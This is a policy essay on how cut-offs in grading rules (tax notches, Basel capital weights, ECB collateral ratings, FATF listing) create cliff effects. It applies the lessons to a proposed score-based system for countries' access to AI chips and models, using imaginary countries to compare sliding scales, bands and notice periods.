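With enforcement weighted at 30 per cent, Arda scored 71.5 and Belan 69.5. The cut-off was 70, so Arda could buy chips freely while Belan needed licences. Regulators call it a cliff effect when a small difference in score produces a large difference in treatment.

A cliff does the most damage when many parties have to follow the same rule. Suppose a country's score slips by one point. If lenders and exporters could judge for themselves, some would become a little more careful and others would change nothing. But if a rule binds them and the slip takes the country below a cut-off, they all have to act at once, whatever they think of the country.

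### Jumps and kinks

A rule can treat safer countries better without creating a cliff. Income tax shows how. Suppose the rate is 10 per cent on incomes up to 100,000 rupees and 12 per cent above that. If the higher rate applies only to the part above 100,000, someone who earns 101,000 pays 10,120 and keeps 90,880. Only the slope changes at the cut-off, which economists call a kink. If the higher rate applies to the whole income, the same person pays 12,120 and keeps 88,880, less than the 90,000 left to someone who earns 100,000. Here the level of tax jumps, and anyone who earns between 100,000 and about 102,300 would do better to earn less. (Economists call such a jump a notch, which has nothing to do with the notches on a rating scale.)

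Pakistan's income tax used to have jumps of this kind. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied all personal tax returns filed there from 2006 to 2008. Many taxpayers reported incomes just below a cut-off, and unusually few just above one. This bunching was stronger among the self-employed, who have more control over what they earn and declare. Still, in the range where people would have kept more money after tax by earning less, 50 to 80 per cent of the self-employed stayed put, as did about 90 per cent of wage earners. People who had filed before were less likely to make this mistake. In 2008 the government let wage earners choose a schedule in which the marginal rate changed at certain incomes but the total tax owed did not jump, and the bunching disappeared.

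If a higher score brings better treatment, countries would bunch just above the cut-off. Some of this would be welcome, because a government one point short might hire more customs officers, but a government might also only change what it reports. Kleven and Waseem's evidence suggests that about two thirds of the wage earners' response was a real change in earnings and the rest a change in reporting. But a government can't control its score as precisely as a shopkeeper can choose an income to declare, and it can't aim at an unpublished cut-off.

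Companies can often stay just within a threshold. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre can provide up to 12 million TPP to Chinese companies before its chip suppliers need a licence, so an operator could rent out 750 H100s and stop. A blacklisted firm that owns half of a subsidiary could sell 1 per cent of it to escape an ownership rule that starts at 50 per cent. Kleven and Waseem found similar behaviour in Pakistan, where taxpayers paid higher rates if more than half of their income came from self-employment. Some shifted income out of self-employment to avoid the higher rates.

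Enforcers could use this behaviour to find projects that somebody had split up. If many operators reported renting out slightly less than 12 million TPP and hardly any reported slightly more, investigators could start with those just below 12 million.

### The Basel weights, worked through

The rules on bank capital contain several cliffs, and anyone can calculate their height. A bank that lends to a foreign government multiplies the loan by a risk weight, then by 8 per cent, to find the minimum capital it must hold. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach* sets the weights, which give these results for a loan of $100 million:

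| Government's rating | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA− | 0% | $0 |
| A+ to A− | 20% | $1.6 million |
| BBB+ to BBB− | 50% | $4 million |
| BB+ to B− | 100% | $8 million |
| Below B− | 150% | $12 million |
| Unrated | 100% | $8 million |

A one-notch downgrade from A− to BBB+ raises the required capital from $1.6 million to $4 million. The next two notches, down to BBB−, leave it unchanged. One more notch, to BB+, doubles it to $8 million.

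At the first of these cliffs, the bank has to fund the extra $2.4 million of the loan with shareholders' money instead of borrowed money. If shareholders expect a return 10 percentage points higher than the bank's lenders do, the extra cost is $240,000 a year, or about a quarter of a percentage point on the loan. A government would notice that but could usually bear it. The rule also lets national regulators set a lower weight for banks' lending to their own government in its own currency, so the cliff mainly affects lending across borders.

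In the last row of the table, a bank needs $12 million of capital for a loan to a government rated CCC, but only $8 million if the government has no rating. A government that expects a very bad grade would therefore be better off without one. The November 2026 chip rule has a more extreme version of this problem. Officials list the countries where buyers need licences, so a country they have never examined generally gets the same terms as Germany. A smuggler looking for a new route would prefer such a country.

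Bank regulators may also use the OECD's country risk grades instead of ratings. Grades 0 and 1 get a risk weight of zero, grade 2 gets 20 per cent, grade 3 gets 50, grades 4 to 6 get 100 and grade 7 gets 150. At Brazil's 2024 grade of 4, a bank would need $8 million of capital behind the loan, twice as much as at grade 3. The OECD designed its grades to price export insurance and has disclaimed other uses, but the Basel Committee still tied sharp jumps in capital requirements to them. Banks, insurers and cloud companies could likewise tie sharp changes in their own terms to a public list of countries for chip exports.

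### Companies and bonds near a rating change

Companies seem to keep their distance from credit-rating cut-offs. *Do Credit Ratings Really Affect Capital Structure?* confirms an earlier finding by the economist Darren Kisgen that firms on the edge of a rating change tend to borrow less. In *Do Firms Target Credit Ratings or Leverage Levels?*, Kisgen (2009) found that in the year after a downgrade, firms issued less new debt relative to new equity than other firms did, by 1.5 to 2 per cent of their assets. Firms that had fallen to speculative grade were about twice as likely as others to reduce their debt.

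A company in trouble has other reasons to borrow less, so this doesn't prove that the rating mattered. Kisgen (2018) used a cleaner test in *The Real and Financial Effects of Credit Ratings*. Moody's adjusts the debt that companies report before it rates them, and in 2006 it changed several of these adjustments. The changes raised some firms' adjusted debt and lowered others', for reasons unrelated to their business. The affected firms changed their borrowing and investment in 2007, especially if they were near the investment-grade line or had bond contracts with terms tied to their rating.

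A cliff can hurt investors even if they see it coming. American insurance companies own about a third of investment-grade corporate bonds, and regulators either forbid them to hold junk bonds or make them keep much more capital against such bonds. Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad (2009), in *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Markets*, followed 1,179 bonds that rating agencies cut from investment grade to junk between 2001 and 2005. Around the time of the downgrade, the typical bond had lost about 10 per cent, after allowing for movements in the wider market. By the twentieth week, that loss had shrunk to about 2 per cent.

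For comparison, the researchers looked at bonds that agencies had cut to BBB−, the lowest grade above junk. Their prices fell by less than 4 per cent and did not recover, as one would expect if investors had simply received bad news. Among the bonds that became junk, those held by insurers with little spare capital fell by more than 14 per cent, compared with less than 8 per cent for those held by well-capitalised insurers. Nobody can observe a bond's true value, and an earlier study had found that insurers sold only a small part of their holdings. But the comparison group makes it hard to attribute the temporary fall to bad news alone.

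Bond prices recovered because other investors were free to buy. Those who bought in the first five weeks and sold about fifteen weeks later earned roughly 6 per cent more than market movements would explain. Chip controls bind every American exporter, so none can step in as those investors did. A country that falls below the cut-off stays short of American chips until officials change its grade or the rule, unless its buyers turn to smugglers.

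### Portugal's one good rating

The way a rule combines several grades can also put a country at the edge of a cliff. Banks in the euro area can borrow from the European Central Bank (ECB) against government bonds, and the ECB ignores part of each bond's value, called the haircut, as a safety margin. According to *Collateral Framework* (Lengwiler and Orphanides, 2023), a cut in a country's credit rating from A to BBB in 2019 would have raised the haircut from 2 to 10 per cent on a government bond with five to seven years to run. A cut from BBB to BB would have raised it to 100 per cent, so that banks could borrow nothing against the bond.

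The ECB uses the best rating from any agency it recognises. By October 2016, three of the four recognised agencies rated Portugal as junk. The fourth and smallest, DBRS of Toronto, rated it BBB (low), its lowest investment grade. Bloomberg's *Portugal Keeps Credit Rating That Ensures Eligibility for QE* (2016) explains that a one-notch downgrade by DBRS would have stopped the ECB from buying Portuguese bonds under its purchase programme. Euromoney's *Rating review puts Portugal on edge* describes how speculation about a downgrade made Portuguese bond prices more volatile before the review. DBRS kept the rating unchanged on 21 October.

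The rule drew criticism from both sides. Orphanides (2022), in *Social Capital and Financial Stability*, complained that it made the Portuguese pay an "unwarranted spread" on their government's debt. GlobalCapital's *Any Port in a ratings storm* objected that the ECB was ignoring the majority in favour of an outlier. The ECB had earlier set the ratings aside in a 2011 decision, *Continued eligibility as collateral of marketable debt instruments*, which accepted Portuguese government debt whatever its rating.

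In April 2020, during the pandemic, the ECB announced that it would disregard new downgrades. Lengwiler and Orphanides show that the gap between Italian and German bond yields then narrowed sharply, and that it widened again after March 2022, when the ECB said it would go back to using current ratings. The ECB was also buying large amounts of bonds in 2020, and interest rates were about to rise in 2022, so the cliff can't explain all of these changes. A discussant replied, in slides published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel (2023), that banks make little use of government bonds to borrow from the ECB and that other investors don't care about the haircut. But *Sovereign Spreads, Central Bank Collateral Frameworks, and Periphery Premia in the Eurozone* (Schuster, 2023) compares bonds before and after the ECB first made eligibility conditional in 2005, and concludes that the change triggered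 the gaps in yields between euro-area governments. The cliff probably raised some countries' borrowing costs, but the size of the effect is unsettled.

### Poor countries near the World Bank's threshold

The World Bank's International Development Association (IDA) lends to poor countries on easy terms, and eligibility depends partly on whether income per head is below a threshold. Galiani, Knack and colleagues (2016) found in *The Effect of Aid on Growth* that aid as a share of national income falls by about 59 per cent on average after a country crosses the threshold. The fall is so large partly because other donors also cut back. *Interactions Among Donors' Aid Allocations* reports that they respond to the threshold itself, not to how much IDA pays out.

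A government close to the threshold therefore has a motive to understate its country's income. *Interactions Among Donors' Aid Allocations* looked for countries bunching just below the threshold and found no sign of it. Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017), in *Does it pay to be poor?*, found no bunching in the revised figures either, and suggested that revisions had removed most or all of any bias in the first releases. That is only partly reassuring, because lenders have to act on the figures they have at the time. There may also be too few countries near the threshold for modest cheating to show up.

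An access score for AI might be easier to manipulate because it would include a government's own count of inspections or seized servers, which outsiders would have few ways to revise later.

### Remedies and their record

In 2010 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the large economies, published principles for reducing reliance on rating agencies. It asked regulators to remove ratings from their rules wherever they could find an alternative, and banks and investors to do their own analysis.

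Regulators have followed this advice only in part. The handbook *Basel IV* reports that the United States doesn't allow ratings in its bank rules, and that the Basel Committee dropped ratings from the first draft of its reforms but restored them in the second. Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* notes that the Committee removed an option to base a bank's risk weight on that of its government. The Committee left the weights for governments to a separate review, and they still have the same steps. A regulator who replaces ratings with the OECD's grades also keeps the steps.

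Moving a cut-off doesn't remove the cliff either. In April 2020 the ECB also lowered the minimum rating for collateral, but FEPS's *Collateral Easing with Disciplinary Dysfunction* (2020) pointed out that if an asset fell below BBB−, its haircut would still jump drastically.

Another remedy is to combine several raters, so that one outlier can't decide a country's treatment. The ECB (2025) decided to use the second-best rating for private companies' debt, and to lower the rating by one notch for any asset that has only one. It kept the best-rating rule for euro-area governments. If it had used second-best ratings for governments in 2016, Portugal would already have been below the cut-off. An average or a median is harder for one rater to move, but it still creates a cliff wherever a rule applies a cut-off to it. Averaging also removes only the errors that raters don't share, and chip controls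 have only one rater.

Transition periods give countries time to adjust. The United Nations keeps a list of least developed countries, which receive trade preferences and other help. A country must normally qualify for removal at two consecutive reviews, three years apart, and then has about three years to prepare. After it leaves the list, the European Union extends its duty-free access for at least another three years. The UN also sets the income level for leaving the list about 20 per cent above the level for joining it, so a country near the line doesn't move on and off with each new estimate. Only eight countries had left by the end of 2024, most of them small, so it's hard to say how much the delay helped.

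The ECB's experience suggests that delay mostly helps with short commitments. In March 2022, it gave two years' notice that ratings would return. Lengwiler and Orphanides observe that the gap in yields on two-year bonds reacted slowly, since those bonds would mature before the rule came back. The gap on longer bonds widened right away. A data centre that will run for fifteen years is like the longer bonds, so a company planning one would probably change its plans as soon as it heard that its country might lose access.

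For chips, notice has a further drawback. If officials announce that they will tighten controls on a country in six months because of smuggling, smugglers have six months to import as much as they can. It makes more sense to restrict new shipments at once and give notice to existing data centres, as the November 2026 rule did when it gave 90 days to those already serving Chinese customers. Setting different cut-offs for entering and leaving a tier doesn't have this drawback. Officials could admit a country to the top tier at a score of 75 and remove it only below 65, so that an error of a few points wouldn't move it back and forth between tiers.

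### A chip allowance without a cliff

In 2025 Finland was in the top tier and neighboring Estonia was in the middle one. Without published scores, nobody outside government knows how close Estonia came to the top tier.

Arda and Belan do have scores. Suppose that a government allows 50,000 chips over three years to countries that score from 50 up to 70, and 250,000 to those from 70 to 90. It could replace the cut-off with a sliding scale:

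Allowance = 7,500 × (score − 50)

Countries scoring below 50 would get nothing, and the allowance would reach its maximum of 300,000 chips at a score of 90. If countries' scores are evenly spread between 50 and 90, the total number of chips would be the same under both rules.

| | Score | Allowance with a cut-off at 70 | Allowance on the sliding scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arda | 71.5 | 250,000 | 161,250 |
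| Belan | 69.5 | 50,000 | 146,250 |
| Difference | 2 | 200,000 | 15,000 |

The choice of weights would still matter on a sliding scale, but less. If officials raised the weight on enforcement to 50 per cent, Arda's score would fall to 62.5, and the country would lose 67,500 chips, compared with 200,000 under the cut-off.

A sliding scale spreads errors out without removing them. Suppose again that a score can be wrong by up to 10 points. On the sliding scale, a country whose true score is 70 would get an allowance that was wrong by 37,500 chips on average and by 75,000 at most. Under the cut-off, it would have an even chance of losing 200,000. But a country with a true score of 80 would always get the right allowance under the cut-off, because no error could take its score below 70, while on the sliding scale its allowance would be wrong by the same 37,500 on average. The sliding scale is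 better if one large mistake does more harm than many small ones, as is probably the case for a country with half-built data centres.

The method works better for chips, rented computing power and online use than for model weights. A government can vary the quantity of chips and computing power a country gets, and can adjust online use through limits on volume or stricter guardrails. Access to a model's weights is all or nothing, because the model won't run on only part of them. A government could let safer countries have more capable models, but each model would still have its own cut-off.

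A smooth rule also works poorly where the danger rises abruptly at a threshold. If the main worry is a single cluster large enough to train a frontier model, an allowance of 160,000 chips could be too generous even for a fairly safe country. A separate limit on the size of each cluster would address that danger more directly than a low national allowance.

### What the sliding scale costs

The first drawback is complexity. Every country scoring between 50 and 90 would have its own allowance, and exporters would have to check how much of it was left before each large sale. The allowances would also change whenever officials revised the scores, making it harder for buyers to plan. Fixing the allowances for three years would help, but officials might then be unable to act on new evidence of smuggling during that time unless they kept the power to suspend shipments.

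People may also misread a gradual rule. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* found that South African taxpayers seem to treat the income at which tax begins as a jump in the tax they owe, though it is only a kink. A government scoring 49 might similarly see reaching 50 as a large gain, although it would get no chips at 50 and only 7,500 at 51.

Bargaining would probably be a bigger problem. With one cut-off, only countries near it have much reason to dispute their scores. On the sliding scale, one point is worth 7,500 chips to almost every country, or $225 million of hardware at an assumed $30,000 per chip. Governments would argue over how each customs reform and court case was scored, and richer ones could afford more lawyers and lobbyists. The grading government could also trade points for favours, which would be less conspicuous than trading a place in a higher tier.

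Narrower tiers would avoid some of this. If officials divided the range from 50 to 90 into eight bands of five points and gave each band the allowance at its midpoint, Arda would get 168,750 chips and Belan 131,250. The jump between bands would be 37,500 chips instead of 200,000, and four out of five one-point revisions would leave a country's allowance unchanged. Exporters could look up the allowance in a table with eight rows.

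## Downgrades that worsen the risk they measure

Narrow bands limit what Belan loses if its score slips by a point. They help less if the loss makes Belan riskier, because its score will then slip again. Economists call a downgrade procyclical if it comes in bad times and makes them worse. When a government's credit rating is downgraded, lenders charge it more interest, which makes default more likely and gives the rating agency grounds for another downgrade.

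### East Asia in 1997

The best-known dispute about procyclical ratings concerns the East Asian crisis of 1997, when foreign lenders stopped renewing short-term loans to the region's banks and companies. The rating agencies had concentrated on government finances, which were in order, and gave too little weight to private debts. Early in 1997 Moody's rated South Korea A1 and Thailand A2. By the end of December it rated both Ba1, one notch below investment grade. Korea's entire six-notch fall came in November and December.

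Ferri, Liu and Stiglitz (1999), in *The Procyclical Role of Rating Agencies*, argued that the agencies had cut ratings too far. They converted Moody's ratings of 17 countries from 1989 to 1998 into numbers, with five points to a notch, and estimated how these depended on growth, inflation, budget and trade balances, debt, income and OECD membership. They then compared the model's predicted ratings with the actual ones.

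Before the crisis, Korea's actual rating was about two notches higher than predicted, and Thailand's was one to two notches higher. During the crisis the actual ratings fell much further than the predicted ones, and the model never put either country below investment grade. The results were similar when the researchers added short-term debt, which the agencies admitted they had neglected, and when they used market interest rates to measure the size of each notch. The researchers argued that the agencies were embarrassed at having missed the crisis and rated more harshly to rebuild their reputations.

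The model, however, explained only about a third of the variation in ratings. Such a model's predictions bunch around the average, so they tend to be too low for highly rated countries and too high for poorly rated ones. A country that fell from A1 to Ba1 would probably look overrated before the fall and underrated after it, even if the agency had rated it correctly both times for reasons the model left out.

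*Sovereign credit ratings* (Mora, 2006) also compared predicted and assigned ratings. Mora agreed that the agencies had rated the countries too highly before the crisis, but found that assigned ratings roughly matched predictions during it and rose more slowly than predicted afterwards. On this account, ratings were slow to change in both directions.

The two studies therefore disagree only about the crisis itself, and much depends on what counts as a good reason for a downgrade. In her doctoral thesis, *Essays in international finance*, Mora reported that ratings also react to a country's default history and to the interest premium that investors have recently demanded. If panicking investors raise that premium and the agency lowers its rating in response, the downgrade looks excessive to someone who considers only the economy, but reasonable to someone who thinks the panic has made default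 more likely.

Even an excessive downgrade does no harm if lenders ignore it. Kaminsky and Schmukler noted that an early draft of Mora's work accepted that ratings were procyclical but questioned whether the cuts had made credit more expensive or harder to get. *The Role of Rating Agencies in Financial Crises* adds that in most of the countries hit hardest, the downgrades came very shortly before the crisis ended, and in some they continued after recovery had begun. That timing makes it hard to blame the agencies for speeding up the crisis, though a late downgrade could still have slowed the recovery.

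The evidence that the agencies were slow is stronger than the evidence that they overreacted. But slowness can also do damage, because an agency that puts off several small downgrades may have to make them all at once, when lenders are most nervous.

### The same dispute in the euro area

Researchers disagreed again after the euro crisis about whether the downgrades went too far. *An Analysis of the Degree, Changes and Source of Moody's Judgement* (Lennkh and Moshammer, 2018) describes studies that found Portugal, Ireland, Greece and Spain were rated worse than their economies justified. It also describes one that found the cuts matched the economic damage, after years in which ratings had been too optimistic.

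A study of 74 countries from 2003 to 2016 found that a rise of one percentage point in a government's bond yield went with a rating almost one notch lower, or more than one and a half notches lower in the euro area. It also found that a downgrade became more likely as soon as a country's economic figures got worse, but improvements had no such immediate effect on upgrades.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how strong the feedback could be. According to Moody's data for 1994, which Ferri and colleagues quote, yields rose by about one percentage point between Aaa and Baa3, and by another point over the next two notches. A one-notch cut near the investment-grade line therefore adds about half a point to the yield. If each extra point lowers the rating by a notch, that half point lowers it by another half notch, which adds a quarter point to the yield, and so on until the original cut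 has grown to two notches. Well above the line, the cut would grow to only about 1.1 notches. With the euro-area figure, a cut near the line would grow to four.

These are probably overestimates, since bad news moves yields and ratings at the same time, and the two sets of figures come from different decades. But they suggest that feedback is mainly a problem near a cut-off with large consequences.

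### Two accurate ratings for one country

Suppose a government has to renew $100 billion of debt and can afford at most $7 billion a year in interest. Lenders charge 4 per cent if its rating is good and 9 per cent if it is poor. If the rating agency expects repayment and gives a good rating, the government owes $4 billion a year in interest and pays, so the forecast is correct. A forecast of default would also be correct, because the poor rating would raise the interest to $9 billion a year, more than the government can pay.

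*Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011) models this effect for a company whose interest rate depends on its rating. The shareholders decide how far earnings must fall before they stop paying the company's debt, and the rating agency wants only to predict default accurately. A lower rating raises the interest bill, so the shareholders stop paying sooner. That makes default more likely, so the agency has to lower the rating again to stay accurate.

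Manso runs this process from two starting points. If it starts from the most lenient rating policy, the company and the rating agency adjust to each other until neither wants to change, and the company ends up with high ratings and a low risk of default. If it starts from the harshest policy, it can end with low ratings and early default. In his main numerical example, the expected cost of bankruptcy is about 10 per cent of the company's value in the bad outcome and close to zero in the good one.

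There isn't always a trap. If the interest rate is fixed, the rating can't affect default, so both starting points lead to the same outcome. The same is true under one standard assumption about earnings, that a bad year has no tendency to correct itself.

When two outcomes are possible, a small shock can eliminate the good one. If the most the government can pay drops from $4.1 billion to $3.9 billion, it can no longer afford even the lower rate. An accurate agency then has to cut its rating directly from good to poor, although the amount the government can pay has barely changed.

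Manso therefore objects to a kind of stress test that Moody's introduced after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Moody's began checking whether a company could survive the higher payments that a downgrade would trigger. The government in the example would fail that test at 9 per cent, but it is safe at 4 per cent, so failing isn't a reason to downgrade it.

The outcome also depends on which rating contracts use when two agencies disagree. In the model, tying the interest rate to the lower rating leaves only the bad outcome, and tying it to the higher one leaves only the good outcome. By that logic, the European Central Bank's reliance on Portugal's best rating favoured the good outcome, though critics could reply that it also hid a real risk.

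Manso suggests that the agency would choose the good outcome if the company paid it a small fee for as long as the company survived. The fee has to be small compared with the agency's concern for its reputation, or the agency would have a reason to inflate the rating.

Unlike a company, a government can raise taxes or borrow from the International Monetary Fund, as Korea did in 1997. Countries can therefore probably escape the trap more easily than the model implies.

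### Rating across the cycle

An agency can weaken the feedback by reacting less to bad news. A rating of current conditions changes whenever the risk does, but a rating across the cycle is meant to change only when the agency thinks the change in risk will last. Moody's has defended rating across the cycle by saying that investors want stable ratings because a rating change forces them into trades that are expensive to reverse.

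Averaging a country's score over several years can prevent a downgrade after a temporary drop, but it can also delay a downgrade after a lasting one. Suppose an agency uses a three-year average and downgrades countries whose average falls below 65. A country that falls from 80 to 50 for a single year has an average of 70 and keeps its grade. If it stays at 50, its average is 70 in the first year and 60 in the second, so the downgrade comes a year late.

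The harm averaging does depends on how often bad years are temporary. If 20 countries fall to 50 and 12 recover within a year, averaging prevents 12 unnecessary downgrades but leaves eight countries with too much access for a year. Averaging is then worthwhile only if wrongly restricting a country for a year does at least two thirds as much harm as wrongly trusting one for a year.

Stable ratings can also mislead readers about the trend. *What's in the Trend* (Panaretou, Pawlina and Zhai, 2022) modelled company ratings that respond slowly to changes in risk. It estimated that credit quality had slightly improved, even though ratings had gradually declined over the years.

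For AI access, averaging suits the parts of a score that change slowly, such as the quality of courts, but not evidence of smuggling, because chips smuggled out during the extra year won't be recovered.

### Would the loop work for AI?

A credit downgrade directly raises an indebted government's interest bill. Restrictions on American chips would act less directly, through people's choices. A restricted government gets less from cooperating with Washington, so it may enforce export controls less strictly, while its companies look for other suppliers. Both could raise the country's measured risk.

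In a third imaginary country, Ceren, careful export checks cost $20 million a year and full access to American chips is worth $200 million. The checks are worth paying for if they raise Ceren's chance of having full access by more than 10 percentage points. This threshold is the same whether Ceren is trying to keep its access or get it back.

So a downgrade doesn't necessarily weaken Ceren's incentive to enforce. It does if Ceren can no longer affect its grade, for instance because nobody has told it what would restore its access. A good alternative supplier also weakens the incentive. If other chips could replace most of the American ones, access might be worth only $50 million to Ceren, and the checks would have to raise its chance of access by 40 percentage points to be worthwhile.

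If the incentive does disappear, Ceren can get stuck in the same way as Manso's company. Suppose it scores 74 with the checks and 66 without them, and the cut-off is 70. It keeps up the checks if it is trusted and drops them if it is restricted with no way to regain access, so either grade turns out to be accurate. If a smuggling case then takes five points off its score for one year, Ceren falls to 69, loses its access and stops the checks. A year later it scores 66, although it would have been back at 74 if officials had waited.

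A country's measured risk can rise after a downgrade even if its real risk doesn't, because inspectors look harder and so find more. A score that rewards political alignment, as the second criterion of the 2025 rule did, would also fall if Ceren bought Chinese chips, even though those purchases might leave it with fewer American chips to smuggle. If the score counted only diversion, buying Chinese chips wouldn't lower it.

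The shift to other suppliers has more evidence behind it so far than any other part of the loop, and most of that evidence concerns models rather than chips.

### After the June 2026 order

Soon after the US order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's two most advanced models, the French president warned, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, that European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. European leaders met President Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian that month, but RUSI reports that they didn't discuss the order and that the meeting was inconclusive.

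Governments and companies were also planning home-grown AI. The European Commission announced a technological sovereignty package covering European AI tools and the infrastructure for frontier AI. In Britain, a group including the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said it would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

Much of this activity began before the order. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February 2026, and Britain's Sovereign AI Unit started its £500 million investment phase in April. The trade press reported on 9 June, three days before the order, that British firms were building an open-weight national model. The order may still have strengthened the case for these programmes.

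National AI projects have achieved less than their announcements promised. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only the United States and China are credibly on the way to independent frontier AI. Isambard-AI, the British supercomputer for the national model, draws about 5 megawatts, and a single cluster for training a frontier model needs some 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70 per cent have a foreign partner, usually an American one. Many countries are thus moving their dependence on the United States from models to chips or cloud services.

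Chinese open-weight models are a more practical alternative. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, the most downloaded model family on the sharing site Hugging Face, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. RUSI expects restrictions to make such models more attractive. That is plausible, but Qwen's popularity doesn't show how many users the order drove away from American models.

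The alternative became stronger in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. In tests by the British and American governments, it completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models, which the testers ran with their safeguards off. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run the model. A country that adopts Kimi K3 to escape controls on American models may therefore need more American chips.

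### The comparison with satellite navigation

Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe responded with Galileo and China with BeiDou, while Russia restored its older GLONASS network, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. The mere possibility of losing GPS led even American allies to pay for their own system.

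The precedent supports the claim that restriction leads customers to build alternatives, but it doesn't show that those customers become more dangerous. Europeans who use Galileo alongside GPS pose no greater threat to the United States than before. An official who lowered a country's grade for building an alternative would create the loop unnecessarily.

Catching up is also harder in AI. Galileo offered its first services in 2016, and a good enough navigation system stays useful for many years. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, so a country that takes five years to build a rival will probably finish far behind. Most countries can build a model adequate for everyday government work, but it won't replace the best models for defending networks against attackers who have them.

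### When restriction improves enforcement

Restricting access can also reduce the risk. After the November 2026 rule, Thailand and Singapore offered closer checks instead of relaxing their controls, but a few weeks is too short to tell whether they will keep their promises.

The United Arab Emirates is a clearer example of cooperation in exchange for access. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it accepted American export conditions and limits on its work with China to secure its AI partnership with the United States. Unlike most countries, it knew what it would get in return. In terms of the Ceren example, the access was valuable, and the country's own conduct greatly affected its chance of getting it.

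Both effects are possible, and which is stronger probably depends on the published terms. Officials in Ceren can argue for more customs inspectors if the restriction names the missing checks and sets a date for review, but an unexplained restriction helps their colleagues who would rather spend the money on a national model.

### Fixed dates and warning stages

The European Union tried to make downgrades less disruptive after the euro crisis. *Credit ratings and the pricing of sovereign debt during the euro crisis* (2013) notes that the EU adopted new rules on rating agencies in early 2013. The rules require agencies to publish each December the dates on which they will rate governments the following year. The dates must be Fridays, and agencies must announce the ratings after markets close, so that investors have a weekend to read them. An agency may depart from these dates if its other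 legal duties require it, but must explain why.

If AI grades were reviewed on a fixed schedule, perhaps twice a year, governments would know when they might regain access as well as when they might lose it. This would help with the asymmetry that Lennkh and Moshammer found, since officials can easily forget to reconsider a country once the scandal is over. But it would also attract speculation before each review, as happened with Portugal's rating.

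Rating agencies also give warnings. An "outlook" gives the likely direction of a rating over the next year or two, and a "watch" means a decision may come within months. *Variations in Sovereign Credit Quality Assessments across Rating Agencies* (Hill, Brooks and Faff, 2009) studied 129 countries from 1990 to 2006 and found that these warnings were generally strong predictors of rating changes, compared with other public information. A borrower who gets one therefore has reason to take it seriously, and time to respond.

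For chips, officials could prevent stockpiling during a warning by capping the country's monthly imports at their previous average while they investigate. A country that had been importing 3,000 advanced chips a month could then receive at most 9,000 during a 90-day warning. Its data centres could keep expanding at the old rate, and officials would know in advance the most that smugglers could gain from the delay.

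The notice should differ by access channel. A hospital that relies on an online model needs time to test a substitute, and its supplier can limit suspicious uses in the meantime. Notice makes little sense for model weights that haven't yet been sent, because a transfer made during the notice period can't be undone.

### Access guarantees

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that governments negotiate guarantees of access like those they already have for energy and defence supplies. A guarantee would include published criteria for restricting access, consultation beforehand, exceptions for allies and a remedy if the supplier breaks its promise. They also want suppliers to keep serving national cybersecurity agencies and operators of essential services when they cut off everyone else.

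A guarantee of access is hard to make credible. Europe decided to build Galileo, its own satellite navigation system, after half a century in a military alliance with Washington. An American president who can cancel access by letter can probably cancel the guarantee too. Compensation would make the promise more believable, because breaking it would cost money. Arrangements that work without further permission, such as chips already installed in the country, would also help.

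A guarantee may also work a little like Manso's fee. If the supplying country earns money as long as the buyer keeps its access, it has a reason to help the buyer fix its problems. But if the supplier earns a lot, it has a reason to overlook smuggling.

Because no guarantee is certain, Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to have at least two suppliers, preferably one in each producing country, and an open-weight model as a fallback. They also recommend storing the model's weights locally and practising the switch to it. These preparations make a sudden loss of access less harmful, but they also make American access less valuable and so reduce Washington's influence over enforcement.

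### When a sudden downgrade is right

Some losses grow too quickly to allow any notice period. If 5,000 chips a month are leaking through a country, another 15,000 will leak during 90 days of notice, and the government doing the grading has to weigh that definite loss against a feedback effect that may never appear. Where the country's own officials are organising the smuggling, there is little good enforcement for an immediate downgrade to undermine.

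A coup or an invasion can also justify an immediate downgrade. The previous government's record is a poor guide to how the new one will treat a data centre full of American chips or a stored copy of a model's weights. In Manso's terms, the good outcome is no longer available, and keeping the old grade would be inaccurate. Officials can still stop shipments on the first day and set a date, perhaps three months later, by which they must either publish their reasons for continuing the suspension or let it lapse.

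## What listing costs a country and whether it brings reform

Officials who suspend a country's access and promise to publish their reasons need a standard for what counts as a good reason. The closest tested model comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. Its grey list names countries that have serious gaps in their controls and have promised to close them by agreed deadlines (FATF, *grey list*, 2026). FATF's grading is more like grading for AI access than credit ratings are, because it assesses how well a government polices what passes through its territory, and most illicit finance stays hidden.

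### How a country gets on the list

Experts from other governments first review a country against 40 recommendations about laws and institutions, and against 11 outcomes that show whether the laws work. Under FATF's procedures, as they stood in October 2024, a country goes forward for possible listing if it meets any one of these tests:

- It has one of the two lowest ratings on at least 15 of the 40 recommendations.
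- It has one of those ratings on at least three of six core recommendations, which cover matters such as making terrorist financing a crime and checking who bank customers are.
- It is low or moderate on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, and low on at least two.
- It is low on at least six outcomes.

A country that meets one of these tests normally gets a year to work on named problems before FATF decides whether to list it. If it has "fully or largely" dealt with them by then, it leaves the process. If not, it agrees on a revised plan with a deadline for each action, a senior politician commits the government to it, and FATF publishes the country's name.

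A government that won't commit or stalls risks the black list. FATF then asks its members to have their banks apply extra checks, and may later call for countermeasures. In October 2026, Iran and North Korea faced countermeasures and Myanmar faced extra checks, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

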